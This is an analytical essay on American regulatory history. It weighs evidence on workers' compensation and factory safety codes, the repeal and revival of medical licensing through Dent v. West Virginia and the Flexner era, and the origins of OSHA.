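The most common danger in a mine was a roof fall in the room where a miner worked unsupervised. He could reduce the danger by setting timber props, but he lost pay while he did it. Under negligence law, a miner hurt by a roof he had failed to prop would probably get nothing. Under workers' compensation he would get part of his wages regardless of fault, so he had less to lose by working faster and taking more risks. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Employers could have prevented it only by hiring many more supervisors to walk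 between the rooms, which would have cost more than paying the claims.

Compensation may have led miners to take risks that could kill them, even though the death benefit went to their widows, because they would now be paid for the injuries they survived. The same unpropped roof might bruise a man, break his leg or kill him. Better reporting may also explain the rise in recorded deaths, although deaths were harder to hide than injuries under either system. Fishback and Kantor conclude that the miners were no worse off, because they had traded safety for higher earnings. That conclusion holds only if the miners judged the risk correctly, and Crawford thinks that most people judge rare risks badly.

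Coal mining improved in one respect, with explosions becoming less common as mines adopted methods developed by the Bureau of Mines. Congress had set up the Bureau in 1910 to do research and gave it no power to regulate. But six explosions still killed 276 men in 1940, and Congress introduced federal mine inspection the next year.

### Why small firms changed less

Aldrich found that small companies reduced accidents less than large ones, because they paid essentially the same premium whatever their record. About two factory workers in every thousand died in accidents each year, so a workshop with 20 men could expect one death in 25 years. If a workshop had no deaths in ten years, insurers could not tell whether it was very safe or merely lucky, so they charged it the average rate for the industry. Many of the smallest firms were outside the system, since most states exempted employers with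 fewer than five workers.

Even medium-sized firms had little to gain. By Fishback and Kantor's figures, a New Jersey factory with 500 workers would have paid roughly $7,400 a year for insurance. A 10% discount for a good record would have saved about $740, one worker's annual pay, and a safety engineer would have cost at least that much. A company with 10,000 workers that paid its own claims could expect to spend about $88,000 a year on them, so cutting accidents by a third would have saved it about $29,000. The Department of Labor thought the discounts too slight to matter. It gives more credit to the insurers' inspectors, who found hazards and pressed employers to remove them.

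### The Triangle fire and the new factory codes

The rival explanation for safer factories is that states introduced better rules in the same years. The most famous push for them came from the Triangle fire of March 1911. The factory occupied the top three floors of a ten-storey building, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire* (2023) reports that firefighters had to chop through the doors, and describes lax enforcement of the city's building code. Locking the exits was already illegal, so the fire was a failure of enforcement as much as a lack of rules.

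Three months later, New York set up a Factory Investigating Commission. Its staff inspected 3,385 workplaces and its members heard 472 witnesses, according to the Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. Between 1912 and 1914 the legislature passed 13 of the 17 bills the commission proposed, on subjects including fire safety, ventilation, machine guards and elevators. Employers complained that the code was impractical and would drive them out of the state. In 1915 their allies in the legislature passed several bills to weaken it, but the governor vetoed all but one.

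A reform that began in Wisconsin might explain more than New York's code, which cannot explain why steel mills in Pennsylvania or cement works elsewhere became safer. In 1911 Wisconsin created an industrial commission that could write and change specific safety rules without going back to the legislature. Employers and unions sat on the committees that drafted the rules. Six more states set up similar commissions in 1913, and by 1936 this was the main way states regulated workplace safety. Wisconsin also adopted workers' compensation in 1911, so a study that compares states by the date of their compensation laws may credit those laws with lives that the commissions saved. Chelius accounted for whether states had safety regulations but not for how well they enforced them, which varied enormously.

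Against disasters like the Triangle fire, safety rules have an advantage that accident statistics don't measure. A factory with locked exits can have a good accident record until it burns, so an insurer that prices by past accidents gives the owner no reason to unlock them. Compensation was also designed mainly for widows and children. Many of the Triangle dead were young, unmarried women without children, so under compensation their employer would probably have owed their families little.

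### Crawford's argument

Crawford concludes from this history that lawmakers should "just put a price on the harm" and let firms work out how to prevent it. He thinks compensation made factories safer than detailed regulations could have. Aldrich, whom he quotes, found that it was almost impossible to write laws specific enough to enforce but flexible enough for every industry, and that machines often changed soon after a law was passed. An employer who pays for every injury has a reason to look for hazards that inspectors haven't thought of.

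The evidence supports part of the theory. Railroad accidents, and probably machinery deaths, fell after employers became liable, and large firms set up safety departments, as the theory predicts. The coal results show that making someone pay for accidents reduces them only when that person can prevent them at a reasonable cost.

Crawford's comparison with rules is weaker, because the rules he compares with compensation were barely enforced. He acknowledges that states typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops and that juries often acquitted manufacturers. The Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* adds that some states had no inspectors. His comparison therefore shows only that compensation worked better than poorly enforced rules. The federal coupler law of 1893, which had a clear requirement and a deadline, did reduce injuries from the hazard it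 covered.

Compensation was also a government intervention. Legislatures set the payment for each injury, and most of them pressured employers to accept the system by taking away their defences in court. A reader commenting on a copy of Crawford's essay *How factories were made safe* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had to fight for such laws. Crawford replied that many businesses had supported compensation even though they knew it would raise their costs. Both points are right, but neither makes this a case of deregulation, because states replaced a liability system that rarely made employers pay with one that nearly always did.

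A comparison with Europe would better test whether making employers pay for injuries works better than safety rules. Aldrich thought strict machine-guarding laws had led European employers to concentrate on obeying the law, while Americans looked for the cheapest ways to prevent injuries. If that difference mattered, American factories should have become safer faster than European ones with similar machines. Crawford writes that he does not know whether they did.

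## Medicine with, without and again with licences, 1760–1889

Medicine came closer to real deregulation than workplace safety did, because workers' compensation replaced one form of liability with another. In the 1830s and 1840s most of the states that licensed doctors repealed their laws or let them lapse, and for decades almost anyone could treat the sick for money. States began to require licences again in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1889.

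### The first licences

At the time of the Revolution, at most about 200 men in the colonies had a medical degree. Some 3,500 others called themselves doctors, mostly after an apprenticeship, and they competed with untrained practitioners. Throckmorton's undated *Petition to the Governor of the Province of New Jersey* addresses William Franklin, governor from 1763 to 1776. Its signers complained that "ignorant and unskillful" people were endangering patients' lives and limbs and draining their estates.

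Colonial New York and New Jersey gave officials the power to examine and license doctors, and after independence this power passed to the states' medical societies. New York's law of April 1806, reprinted in the Medical Society of the County of New-York's *An act to incorporate medical societies*, set up societies expressly to regulate medicine. A student turned down by a county society could ask the state society to examine him again. *Professionals and populists* (Habinek and Haveman, 2019) counts two states with licensing laws in 1790, twelve in 1820 and sixteen, about two-thirds of all states, in 1825.

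The penalties were light. Most of these laws barred unlicensed healers from suing patients who did not pay, and some added a fine of $5 to $25 (roughly $118 to $588 in 2016 money). New York's fine was at the top of that range. A court there explained in *Finch v. Gridley's Executors* (1841) that an unlicensed practitioner could not sue for his fee and owed $25 for each offence.

The historian Mohr, in *Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from his book on medical licensing, calls the early licences "essentially honorific". Between half and two-thirds of a doctor's bills were unpaid at any time, and suits to collect them rarely succeeded, so a licensed doctor's right to sue was worth little. Mohr goes slightly too far when he writes that lawmakers offered nothing else, since New York had its fine, though fines were hard to enforce. Doctors had to police the trade themselves, and not all of them wanted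 to. In 1827 Illinois could not find enough doctors to fill its licensing board, and Indiana's board folded three years later for lack of examiners.

### Heroic medicine and its rivals

Mainstream doctors called themselves regulars. Their theory, inherited from ancient Greece and Rome, was that illness was an imbalance between blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile. To restore the balance, they bled patients and gave them drugs that made them vomit or emptied their bowels. A favourite drug was calomel, a mercury compound. These treatments, which historians call heroic medicine, had immediate, visible effects and sometimes killed patients.

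Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer with no medical training, patented a gentler system in 1813. It relied on herbs, steam baths and rest, and by the late 1830s his followers claimed tens of thousands of local agents. The homeopaths followed Samuel Hahnemann, a German physician who believed that a drug which causes a symptom in a healthy person will cure it in a sick one, and that diluting the drug makes it stronger. He recommended doses as small as a decillionth of a drop, so homeopathic medicine was often plain water. Homeopaths' patients also got fresh air, a sensible diet and bed rest. The eclectics borrowed from every school but rejected mineral poisons.

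### How doctors lost their monopoly

These rivals stood to gain from ending the regulars' privileges, and they found political allies. Andrew Jackson's Democratic Party had become known for attacking the Bank of the United States as a monopoly, and its politicians said much the same about licensed professions. Georgia, Mississippi and Ohio dissolved their state medical societies. Other states repealed their licensing laws or exempted the regulars' competitors from them.

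In *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915*, Sandvick (2008) counts 13 licensing states in 1830 and two in 1850. Habinek and Haveman find that on the eve of the Civil War regular physicians still controlled licences only in New Jersey, North Carolina and the District of Columbia. Mohr thinks no state had a meaningful licensing law by 1861. He also says Louisiana, Massachusetts and Michigan repealed honorific laws in the 1850s, so Sandvick's count of two must have left out a few such laws.

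Habinek and Haveman followed each state from the year after it began licensing to find out what raised the chance of repeal in any given year. A state where populist presidential candidates, chiefly Jackson and later Democrats, took two-thirds of the vote was about eight times as likely to repeal its licensing law the following year as a state where they took none. Each extra medical college run by a rival sect multiplied the chance of repeal by almost 19.

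Their data contain only twelve repeals, so these numbers are rough. The standard error on the figure of 19 implies a range from about 3 to about 135. The effect of rival colleges was statistically significant in three of their four versions of the analysis, and the effect of the populist vote in all four. Repeal also encouraged the rivals to open more colleges, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. LSE Business Review's *A free market for medical care* (2019), the same researchers' summary for general readers, describes two routes to repeal. In states such as New York and Pennsylvania, strong rival sects built colleges and lobbied against the laws. In the South and on the frontier, Democratic legislators were mainly responsible for repeal.

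### Whether patients were better off

The historian Hamowy argues in *The Early Development of Medical Licensing Laws in the United States, 1875-1900* that heroic medicine "certainly killed large numbers of patients" and that its competitors put some common sense into the care of the sick. He first gave the paper at a libertarian conference in 1978. On this view the licences had protected the more dangerous doctors. Some regulars also thought the treatments dangerous, including John Beck, who warned in a New York medical journal in 1847 and 1848 that bleeding, blistering and mercury could kill. According to Mohr, the homeopaths had a better record than the regulars in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s.

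That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Homeopathy appealed especially to educated people of the upper classes, whose better food and housing gave them a better chance of surviving an epidemic, whoever treated them. Hamowy's conclusion also holds only if repeal moved patients from dangerous doctors to harmless ones, and it can't have moved many. Thomson's followers had spread while the licensing laws were still in force. After repeal, most patients still went to regular doctors, who by Habinek and Haveman's estimate made up about 88% of the country's 55,000 doctors in 1860.

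Repeal could have helped the regulars' patients if competition made their treatments gentler. Hamowy thinks it did, and by mid-century regulars were bleeding and purging less. But leading regulars had begun to attack the old treatments for reasons other than competition, such as French studies that counted patients' outcomes. The change was also slow, and the drug regulars gave most often to Union troops in the Civil War was still a mercury compound.

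The open market was also dangerous because anyone could found a medical college, and many of the new ones existed to make a profit. Some were diploma mills, which sold degrees for little or no study. The number of medical colleges rose from 65 in 1860 to 100 in 1880, and most had almost no entry requirements. Sandvick quotes graduates' examination answers, including "Very many indeed" to the question of how many bones the human body has. The old licensing laws had never restricted who could open a college, so repeal was not the main cause of the bad ones. Even Harvard's medical school was a for-profit business from 1810.

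No existing outcome data can settle the question. Most states did not yet register deaths, and nobody compared the patients of licensed and unlicensed healers on equal terms. Mohr thinks this lack of evidence was the main reason legislators refused to license doctors before the Civil War. Regular doctors could not show that their patients did better than anyone else's, or that their main rivals were doing harm.

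Licensing is usually defended on the grounds that patients know less than doctors about medicine, but in 1840 doctors didn't know which treatments worked either. A licence certified that its holder had learned the mainstream theory, which was wrong, so ending licensing probably did patients little harm. For the same reason, the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if a state stopped licensing doctors whose treatments work.

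### Why licences came back

Regulars founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847, mainly to raise the standard of medical colleges. They also worried about their incomes. A committee told the founding meeting that the country had 40,000 doctors, about one for every 500 people, and that even the hardest-working earned a pittance. Stanford Chaillé, a professor at the University of Louisiana, wrote that higher educational requirements would mean fewer doctors and larger profits for those who remained. In 1867 the AMA urged its members to press every state for a board of examiners.

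Hamowy builds his case on statements like these, and they are strong evidence of capture. Sandvick objects that Hamowy's ideology undermines his article. He agrees that the doctors had ulterior motives, but he thinks they also wanted to get rid of frauds and incompetents. He adds that legislators would not let one school of medicine outlaw another, so in many states the regulars had to share power with organised homeopaths and eclectics. The three groups together prosecuted people who belonged to no powerful group, including midwives and magnetic healers.

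Fifteen states passed some kind of medical law in the 1870s. Many only required a doctor to register a diploma with the county clerk, and these had little effect. One New Jersey clerk accepted a document in Russian, which he could not read. Ohio courts presumed that an accused man had a diploma, and prosecutors found it impossible to prove otherwise.

Illinois went further in 1877 with a law that let its new Board of Health reject diplomas from colleges that were not "in good standing" and examine their graduates itself. In the first year the board received as many as 400 bogus diplomas. The state had about 3,800 practitioners without a degree when the law took effect and 575 by 1890. The total number of doctors fell slightly over those years, although Illinois was growing fast.

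Whether patients gained depends on who left. The board drove out both sellers of fake degrees and people who had learned by apprenticeship, as most American doctors had before the war. Doctors elsewhere noticed the effect on incomes. In 1886 the president of a Detroit medical society calculated that Illinois had 3,000 fewer doctors than it would have had without the law. At $2,500 a year each for nine years, he reckoned, this had "saved" $67.5 million. He wanted Michigan to pass a similar law.

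In Minnesota, a leading AMA official boasted in 1889 that a strict 1887 law had reduced the state's supply of doctors from one for every 750 people to one for every 1,300. Hamowy asks why the public should have welcomed this. His question is hard to reconcile with his account of heroic medicine, since having fewer doctors would have been a good thing if their treatments were killing patients. The question is stronger for the 1880s, when regular doctors were doing less damage, but he offers no evidence that Minnesotans were less healthy as a result.

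### West Virginia and *Dent*

The law that reached the Supreme Court came from West Virginia, which had become a state only during the Civil War. Mohr thinks its regulars had an unusual opportunity, because a small group held political power and the state had to work out all its policies from scratch. George Baird, a war veteran and former mayor of Wheeling, helped push through the law that created the state's Board of Health. An act of March 1882 then required doctors to hold a diploma from a "reputable" college of their own school of medicine, show ten years' continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or pass an examination. Anyone else who practised faced a fine of $50 to $500, up to a year in the county jail, or both.

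Mohr calls this the first genuinely restrictive medical licensing law that any state put into effect, though Illinois also has a claim. By 1880 prosecutors there had filed 93 suits under its act, but they dropped most of them when the defendants promised to leave the state, and only nine people were convicted. George Garrison, once Baird's apprentice and later a member of the same board, fell out with Baird over licensing and shot him dead in the street in Wheeling in March 1891.

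Frank Dent had practised in the small town of Newburg only since 1876, so by March 1881 he had about half of the ten years he needed for the exemption. He had a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the board refused to recognise the college as reputable. He kept practising, and a jury convicted him after both sides agreed on the facts. The judge fined him $50. Dent appealed, arguing that his practice was property, built up over six years of work and investment in books and instruments, and that the state had taken it without due process of law. His lawyer compared the law to one that forbade a man to live in his own house without the consent of an arbitrary board.

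The Court ruled against Dent in January 1889, by eight votes to none according to Ballotpedia's *Dent v. West Virginia*. In the opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia*, Justice Stephen Field agreed with Dent that everyone has the right to follow a lawful occupation, and that the state cannot take it away arbitrarily, any more than it can take land. But he held that a state may set conditions to protect the public, however strict, as long as they suit the occupation and people can meet them through reasonable study. Field justified licensing doctors by what economists now call the information gap. Anyone may need a doctor, he wrote, but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on the licence.

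Field's test was easy for a state to pass. West Virginia did not have to show that graduates of reputable colleges cured more patients than Dent did, and Field mostly let the state decide which qualifications were necessary. He added that states could demand more of doctors already in practice as medical knowledge advanced. Doctors in other states could now push for laws like West Virginia's with little fear that courts would strike them down.

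## Stricter medical licensing and mortality, 1889–1940

When the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's law in *Dent*, doctors still had few treatments that worked. Mohr calls the ruling a "policy wager", according to *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation*, a guide to the literature. The Court let states demand scientific training, expecting that patients would benefit once the science had improved. States demanded much more training over the next fifty years, and economists have since compared states and counties to see whether this reduced deaths.

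### How the requirements rose

Every state had a medical licensing law by 1900, but many of the laws were weak. According to *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019), only 22 states required both a diploma and an examination, and six accepted any diploma. As late as 1906, 13 states licensed people who had never graduated from medical school.

*Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim 2004) lists seven requirements that states introduced between 1870 and 1930. States usually began with a licensing law and a board to run it. After 1900 they added an examination, a medical degree of at least four years, and two years of college before medical school. Some later required a hospital internship or separate qualifications in basic science.

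The AMA pushed for most of this. In 1904 it set up a Council on Medical Education, and a year later it recommended that medical students finish high school and then study for five years, including a year of biology, chemistry and physics. From 1907 it published ratings of the schools. An A school was acceptable, a B school could be improved, and a C school needed complete reorganisation. State boards gave the ratings legal force by using them to decide which diplomas to accept, and by 1914 a total of 31 states refused to license graduates of C schools. The AMA therefore had influence over how many new doctors would compete with its members.

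### The Flexner report

The AMA could not openly criticise the schools, so in 1908 its council suggested that the Carnegie Foundation, a charity for college teachers, study them. The foundation hired the educator Abraham Flexner, who assessed every medical school in the United States and Canada on its entrance requirements, teaching staff, finances, laboratories and access to patients. His report, published in June 1910, described most American schools as very poor and some as frauds. He also thought the country had far too many doctors, and he recommended closing all but 28 of the schools (Schmick, 2022, *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*). The *San Francisco Examiner* told its readers that three-quarters of doctors were quacks.

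Medical schools had begun to close before the Flexner Report. The country had 162 in 1904, 95 in 1915 and about 80 in 1923. The number of new graduates fell from 5,700 in 1906 to 2,700 in 1921, and the number of doctors per 10,000 people fell from 17 to 14. Many schools closed because they could not afford laboratories, hospital places and full-time professors. In 1913 Johns Hopkins spent $110,000 on its full-time departments of medicine, surgery and paediatrics, and patients' fees covered only $10,000.

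It is hard to say how much of this was due to licensing. By 1908, 57 schools already required at least a year of college, while only a handful of states did so in 1910 (Moehling, Niemesh and colleagues, 2019, *Medical education reforms and the origins of the rural physician shortage*). The historian Samuel Baker thinks the laws requiring four-year degrees may only have confirmed what most schools were doing. But weaker schools had little reason to change until states rejected their diplomas, and Flexner thought legislation would be needed. Studies of the period's results therefore measure the combined effect of the laws and the schools' own reforms.

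Flexner's report is also a test of what information can do without a legal requirement. Andrews (2022), in *Reporting versus Reputation*, followed doctors in New York State, outside New York City, from 1903 to 1914. After the report, doctors from badly rated schools who had arrived in a town within the previous two years became about three times as likely to move away or retire. He detected no effect on doctors from the same schools who had been there longer, probably because their patients already trusted them. Publicity therefore did little to remove the poorly trained doctors already in practice, and neither did stricter licensing, since states usually let existing doctors keep practicing.

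### Deaths in states with stricter rules

Law and Kim scored each state by how many of the seven requirements it had in force. They compared these scores with death rates in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, allowing for income, the share of people living in towns, the number of doctors per head, and lasting differences between states. The table gives the estimated effect of one extra requirement.

| Cause of death | Change in the death rate | Statistically significant |
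|---|---|---|
| All causes | +140 per 100,000 people | No |
| Cancer | +0.2 per 100,000 people | No |
| Diabetes | −0.4 per 100,000 people | No |
| Infants, all causes | −7.8 per 1,000 infants | Yes |
| Childbirth | −1.0 per 1,000 live births | Yes |
| Appendicitis | −1.8 per 100,000 people | Yes |

Most of the pattern is what one would expect if licensing made doctors better. Nobody could do much about cancer, but a skilled doctor could remove an appendix cleanly or manage a difficult birth. Diabetes fits less well, because doctors had insulin from 1922. The estimate for deaths from all causes is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction, with a margin of error from about 270 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 550 more.

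The estimates for infants and mothers are probably too large, because Law and Kim did not account for changes that affected the whole country at once, such as cleaner milk and water. Infant deaths were falling nearly everywhere while states were adding requirements, so the estimated effect of the index may include improvements that had other causes.

The estimate for childbirth implies that each extra requirement prevented about 100 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, when the rate was about 700. That would be a remarkably large effect for a rule that applied only to new doctors. The country had about 135,000 doctors in 1909, so if schools produced about 4,000 graduates a year, only about 30% of doctors would have trained under a new rule after ten years. However, Law and Kim got similar results when they used each state's earlier score, which allows some time for new doctors to arrive.

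Their method also leaves out any harm from having fewer doctors, because it compares states as if they all had the same number per head. By their figures, one more doctor per 1,000 people was associated with 10.6 fewer appendicitis deaths per 100,000. Requiring two years of college reduced the number of doctors by 0.28 per 1,000, about a sixth of the national figure. Losing that many would have added about three appendicitis deaths per 100,000, more than the 1.8 that an extra requirement prevented. The average requirement cut the number of doctors by only 0.04 per 1,000, which would leave about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100,000 overall. This calculation is rough, partly because the college requirement may have improved doctors more than the others did. The index can't show this because it gives every requirement the same weight.

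Each additional licensing requirement was also associated with about one more malpractice appeal per million people per decade. Courts judged a doctor by the standard of care in his area, and Law and Kim suggest that licensing made that standard easier to define, which would have made malpractice liability work better.

### Midwives

Midwife licensing allows a cleaner test. Around 1900 most women gave birth at home with one attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, and most states did not regulate midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities began requiring midwives to have a licence. The standards varied widely. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognised school and an examination. Mississippi required neither and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence.

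Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the staggered dates of the laws in a difference-in-differences study of maternal deaths. Unlike Law and Kim, they controlled for national changes in each year. They also used deaths from typhoid and from tuberculosis outside the lungs to account for the quality of each state's water and milk. They found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births, and may have slightly reduced infant deaths.

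States passed these laws while knowledge of germs was spreading, so deaths among mothers might have fallen without them. To check this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better general hygiene should also have reduced. They found no sign that the laws reduced these deaths. The check does not rule out the effects of other programmes for mothers that a state may have started at the same time.

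The size of the effect is plausible. Midwives attended about half of births in 1900 and 11–13% in 1935. If they attended a third on average, and their patients faced the same risk as other mothers, deaths among those patients would have had to fall by about 22% to produce this effect. Infection of the womb after childbirth caused 38% of maternal deaths over the period, and clean hands could prevent much of it.

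The laws might also have sent more mothers to doctors, but this would not obviously have helped. Doctors carried infections from their other patients and often used forceps and anaesthetics unnecessarily. Studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives, though doctors also saw the more complicated cases.

Doctors nevertheless blamed midwives for the infections, and many wanted to abolish midwifery. Midwives, many of them Black or foreign-born, had little political power to resist. Doctors campaigned for these laws at least partly to discredit their competitors, yet the laws seem to have saved mothers' lives.

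### Counties near closed medical schools

In the most recent of the three studies, *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined the supply of doctors. They measured how exposed each American county was to medical school closures between 1900 and 1930. A county was more exposed if the schools that closed were nearby, had produced many graduates, and closed early.

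The method works because doctors tended to stay near their schools. *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that about 90% of graduates settled within 200 miles. In that version, the average county was within 200 miles of closing schools that had trained 3.8% of the country's new doctors. Each percentage point reduced the number of doctors per head by about 0.6%, so the average county had 2.3% fewer doctors per head.

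In the 2025 version, which counts medical school closures within 300 miles, doctors per person fell by 4%. The drop would have been larger if some doctors had not moved in or delayed retirement. Infant deaths fell by 8% and other deaths by 4%.

Stricter licensing could reduce deaths if the doctors it kept out would have been worse than the alternative, whether that was another doctor, a nurse or nobody. A badly trained doctor could infect a mother, injure a baby with forceps or operate with dirty instruments. For this to explain the results, though, the excluded doctors must have been very bad. Suppose they would have treated 4% of infants, who instead went to average doctors. Infant deaths would fall by 8% only if the excluded doctors' patients would have died at more than three times the rate of average doctors' patients.

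A less extreme version is that the closures changed where new doctors had trained as well as how many there were. Suppose a county with 100 doctors lost 12 from the closed schools and attracted 8 from better ones. It would then have 4% fewer doctors, but 12% of its patients would have switched to a better doctor. Those patients would have had to be dying at about 1.7 times the usual rate, which is still high but easier to believe.

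Other evidence from the period suggests that the quality of care mattered. The Duke Endowment, a charity, paid to modernise hospitals and helped them attract qualified staff. Hollingsworth and others found that its grants reduced infant deaths, especially among Black infants. But the grants also paid for buildings and equipment, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to better doctors.

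Geography may also account for part of the fall in deaths near closed schools. Most of the schools that closed between 1900 and 1920 were in large cities, where death rates were falling quickly as water and sewage systems improved. Counties near the closures might have become healthier even if every school had stayed open. The 2023 version showed that the drop in the number of doctors remained after leaving out counties within 50 miles of a closure, but its table did not include this check for deaths. The estimated fall in infant deaths was also only 4.2% in that version, which used a smaller radius, so the size of the effect is less well established than its direction.

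### Doctors' incomes

The best-known argument that doctors gained at the public's expense comes from a 1945 book on professional incomes by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets. Its chapter *Incomes in the Five Professions* compared the earnings of doctors and dentists, using survey data from around 1930. Doctors earned more, even after an adjustment for their longer training. Friedman and Kuznets attributed the difference to licensing rules that the AMA had lobbied for. In 1962, Friedman argued that states should abolish medical licensing.

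Admissions figures support Friedman and Kuznets. Between 1926 and 1941 medical schools accepted only about 60% of applicants, while dental schools accepted over 83% in 1941. About 96% of candidates passed the medical licensing examination, so the main barrier was getting into medical school. In another chapter, *Other Determinants of Professional Income*, they found that doctors earned less relative to dentists in the West South Central states, which had 3.18 doctors per dentist, than in the West North Central states, which had 1.78. They called this evidence "merely suggestive".

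Law and Kim used the same survey data, for 1929–32, to test whether doctors earned more in states with stricter rules. They found no significant effect on doctors' incomes or on the ratio of doctors' incomes to dentists'. The estimated gain in doctors' income after costs from one extra requirement was 0.3%, with a margin of error of about 8% either way.

The retest is weaker evidence against Friedman and Kuznets than it appears. By 1929 nearly every state had an examination and required a four-year degree, so the retest could compare states only on the other three requirements. If the common requirements had raised doctors' pay nationwide, a comparison of states would not detect it. Law and Kim also allowed for lasting differences between states, so their result depends on the few states that changed their rules during those four years. A new rule would have kept out very few doctors in so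 short a time, and the Depression was disrupting everyone's income. The retest shows that the last few requirements didn't quickly raise pay in the states that adopted them, but it leaves open whether the whole system raised pay.

Law and Kim base a broader argument against capture on the growth of eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930. They found that licensing slowed growth in only four: doctors, dentists, vets and architects. Apart from architects, these occupations sell directly to customers, who can suffer badly from poor work. Licensing did not keep people out of barbering, where mistakes do little harm. But capture theory could also explain the difference, since doctors were far better organised than barbers. Tradesmen may have wanted licensing both to protect the public and to raise their prices. Law and Kim repeat a story from a 1952 survey of state licensing in which some tradesmen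 told a governor they wanted "a little of each" from a licensing law.

### Women, Black doctors and rural patients

Law and Kim's retest concerns only incomes. It does not address who lost the chance to become a doctor, or which patients lost theirs.

Women made up 6% of American doctors in 1900 and 4% in 1940. In 1895 eight women's medical schools taught 41% of female medical students. Two closed before 1900, and only one was left after 1918. Among mixed schools, 67% of those where women were at least a fifth of the students in 1893–94 had closed by 1910, compared with 39% of the others. In *Shut Down and Shut Out*, Moehling and colleagues trace this mainly to a lack of money.

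Women also lost places at the schools that stayed open. When a school began to require two years of college, women's share of its students fell by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of 5.7%. In a 2009 study of state licensing laws, Law and Marks had found no effect on whether women reported themselves as physicians in the census.

Moehling and colleagues reply that many schools adopted the requirements before their states did, so comparing the dates of the laws misses much of the effect. By their account, the schools' own reforms, which the AMA promoted, shut women out at least as much as the laws did.

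In 1910 the country had seven medical schools for Black students, most of them short of money, according to *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors*. Flexner wrote that five were "in no position to make any contribution of value". In *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020) counted 13 historically Black medical schools that closed in the period around his report. They estimated that five of these might have trained another 35,315 graduates had they stayed open. The estimate assumes that the closed schools would have grown like the four that survived, which is doubtful given how little money they had. Even a small fraction of that number would have mattered to Black patients, whom the closed schools had mainly served. The AMA later apologised to Black doctors for its history of discrimination, according to University of Georgia's *How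 Modern Medicine Forgot Rural America*.

Rural areas lost doctors too. Moehling and colleagues studied the rural shortage using medical directories for California, Mississippi, New York and North Carolina. The share of recent graduates practising in places with fewer than 10,000 people fell from a third in 1909 to 16% in 1921, while the share of established doctors fell only from 34% to 29%. In 1909, graduates of schools that did not require college were three times as likely to settle in a small place as graduates of schools that did.

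Stricter schools may have deterred poor and rural students, who were the most likely to go home to practise, or the training there may have made graduates want to work near hospitals. The data can't separate these explanations. In North Carolina, where the researchers could trace birthplaces, doctors born in rural areas were about 45 percentage points more likely to practise in one. Attending a stricter school lowered that likelihood by about half as much. Doctors were also moving to towns for other reasons. A 1924 study argued that the reforms were at most a secondary cause, because doctors trained under the old system were also leaving the countryside for better pay.

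The imbalance has lasted. About 20% of Americans now live in rural areas, but only 11.4% of doctors practise there. Shumway (2022), in *Where Do Doctors Work*, used listings from 1909 to 2011 and found that where doctors practise is still closely related to where medical schools are.

If Clay and colleagues are right, a county that lost its badly trained doctors in the 1910s may have been better off. Having no doctor became more harmful as medicine improved. Law and Kim estimate that once insulin was available in the 1920s, states with more doctors per head had fewer deaths from diabetes, while stricter licensing made no measurable difference.

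## How OSHA came about, 1936–1971

Nearly every state tightened its medical licensing between 1900 and 1940, but workplace safety rules stayed uneven. Many legislatures gave inspectors too little money, and some did not give them the right to enter workplaces. According to the Department of Labor, states with strict laws tended to lose industry to states without them, so states had a reason to stay lenient. A national rule would have ended that competition, but for decades Congress protected only particular groups of workers.

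The Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act of 1936 covered companies that sold to the federal government and let the Labor Department ban contract work done under hazardous conditions. The department at first relied on informal guidelines known as the Green Book. In December 1960 it made most of them binding, without warning or a hearing, and barred states from applying their own codes to contractors. At hearings in March 1964, more than 100 witnesses, mostly from industry, attacked the new rules. They said the rules were illegal and technically poor, and would hold back innovation and weaken companies' voluntary safety work.

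Much of that voluntary work followed consensus standards, which private standards bodies wrote after consulting the interested parties. A company could follow a standard in full, in part or not at all.

Federal rules had a better start on the docks. In 1958 Congress let the Labor Department set safety standards for longshoremen and harbour workers, and the department began enforcing them in 1960. It reports that compliance was good and that accident rates fell sharply, but it was judging its own programme, which covered very few workers.

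### The injury record

Aldrich gives these injury rates per million hours worked.

| Industry | 1945 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18.6 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Coal mining | 60.7 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 42.6 |

The manufacturing injury rate rose 27% in the 1960s and ended the decade higher than in 1950. In 1970, about three in every hundred full-time manufacturing workers had an injury. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, dates the start of the rise to 1963.

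Donnelly (1982), in *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, cites National Safety Council figures showing that accidents killed 13,800 workers in 1960 and 14,200 in 1967. The workforce grew faster, so the death rate fell from 21 to 19 per 100,000. It fell about 1.4% a year, slightly slower than the roughly 2% a year since 1933, though rounding makes the comparison rough. The council's injury rate for all workers also fell slightly, and Donnelly concludes that workplaces were not getting more dangerous. But his figures stop in 1967 and include people in shops and offices, so factories could have become more dangerous even as the overall rates fell. The claim that work was already getting safer before OSHA is true of deaths but not of factory injuries in the decade before the law.

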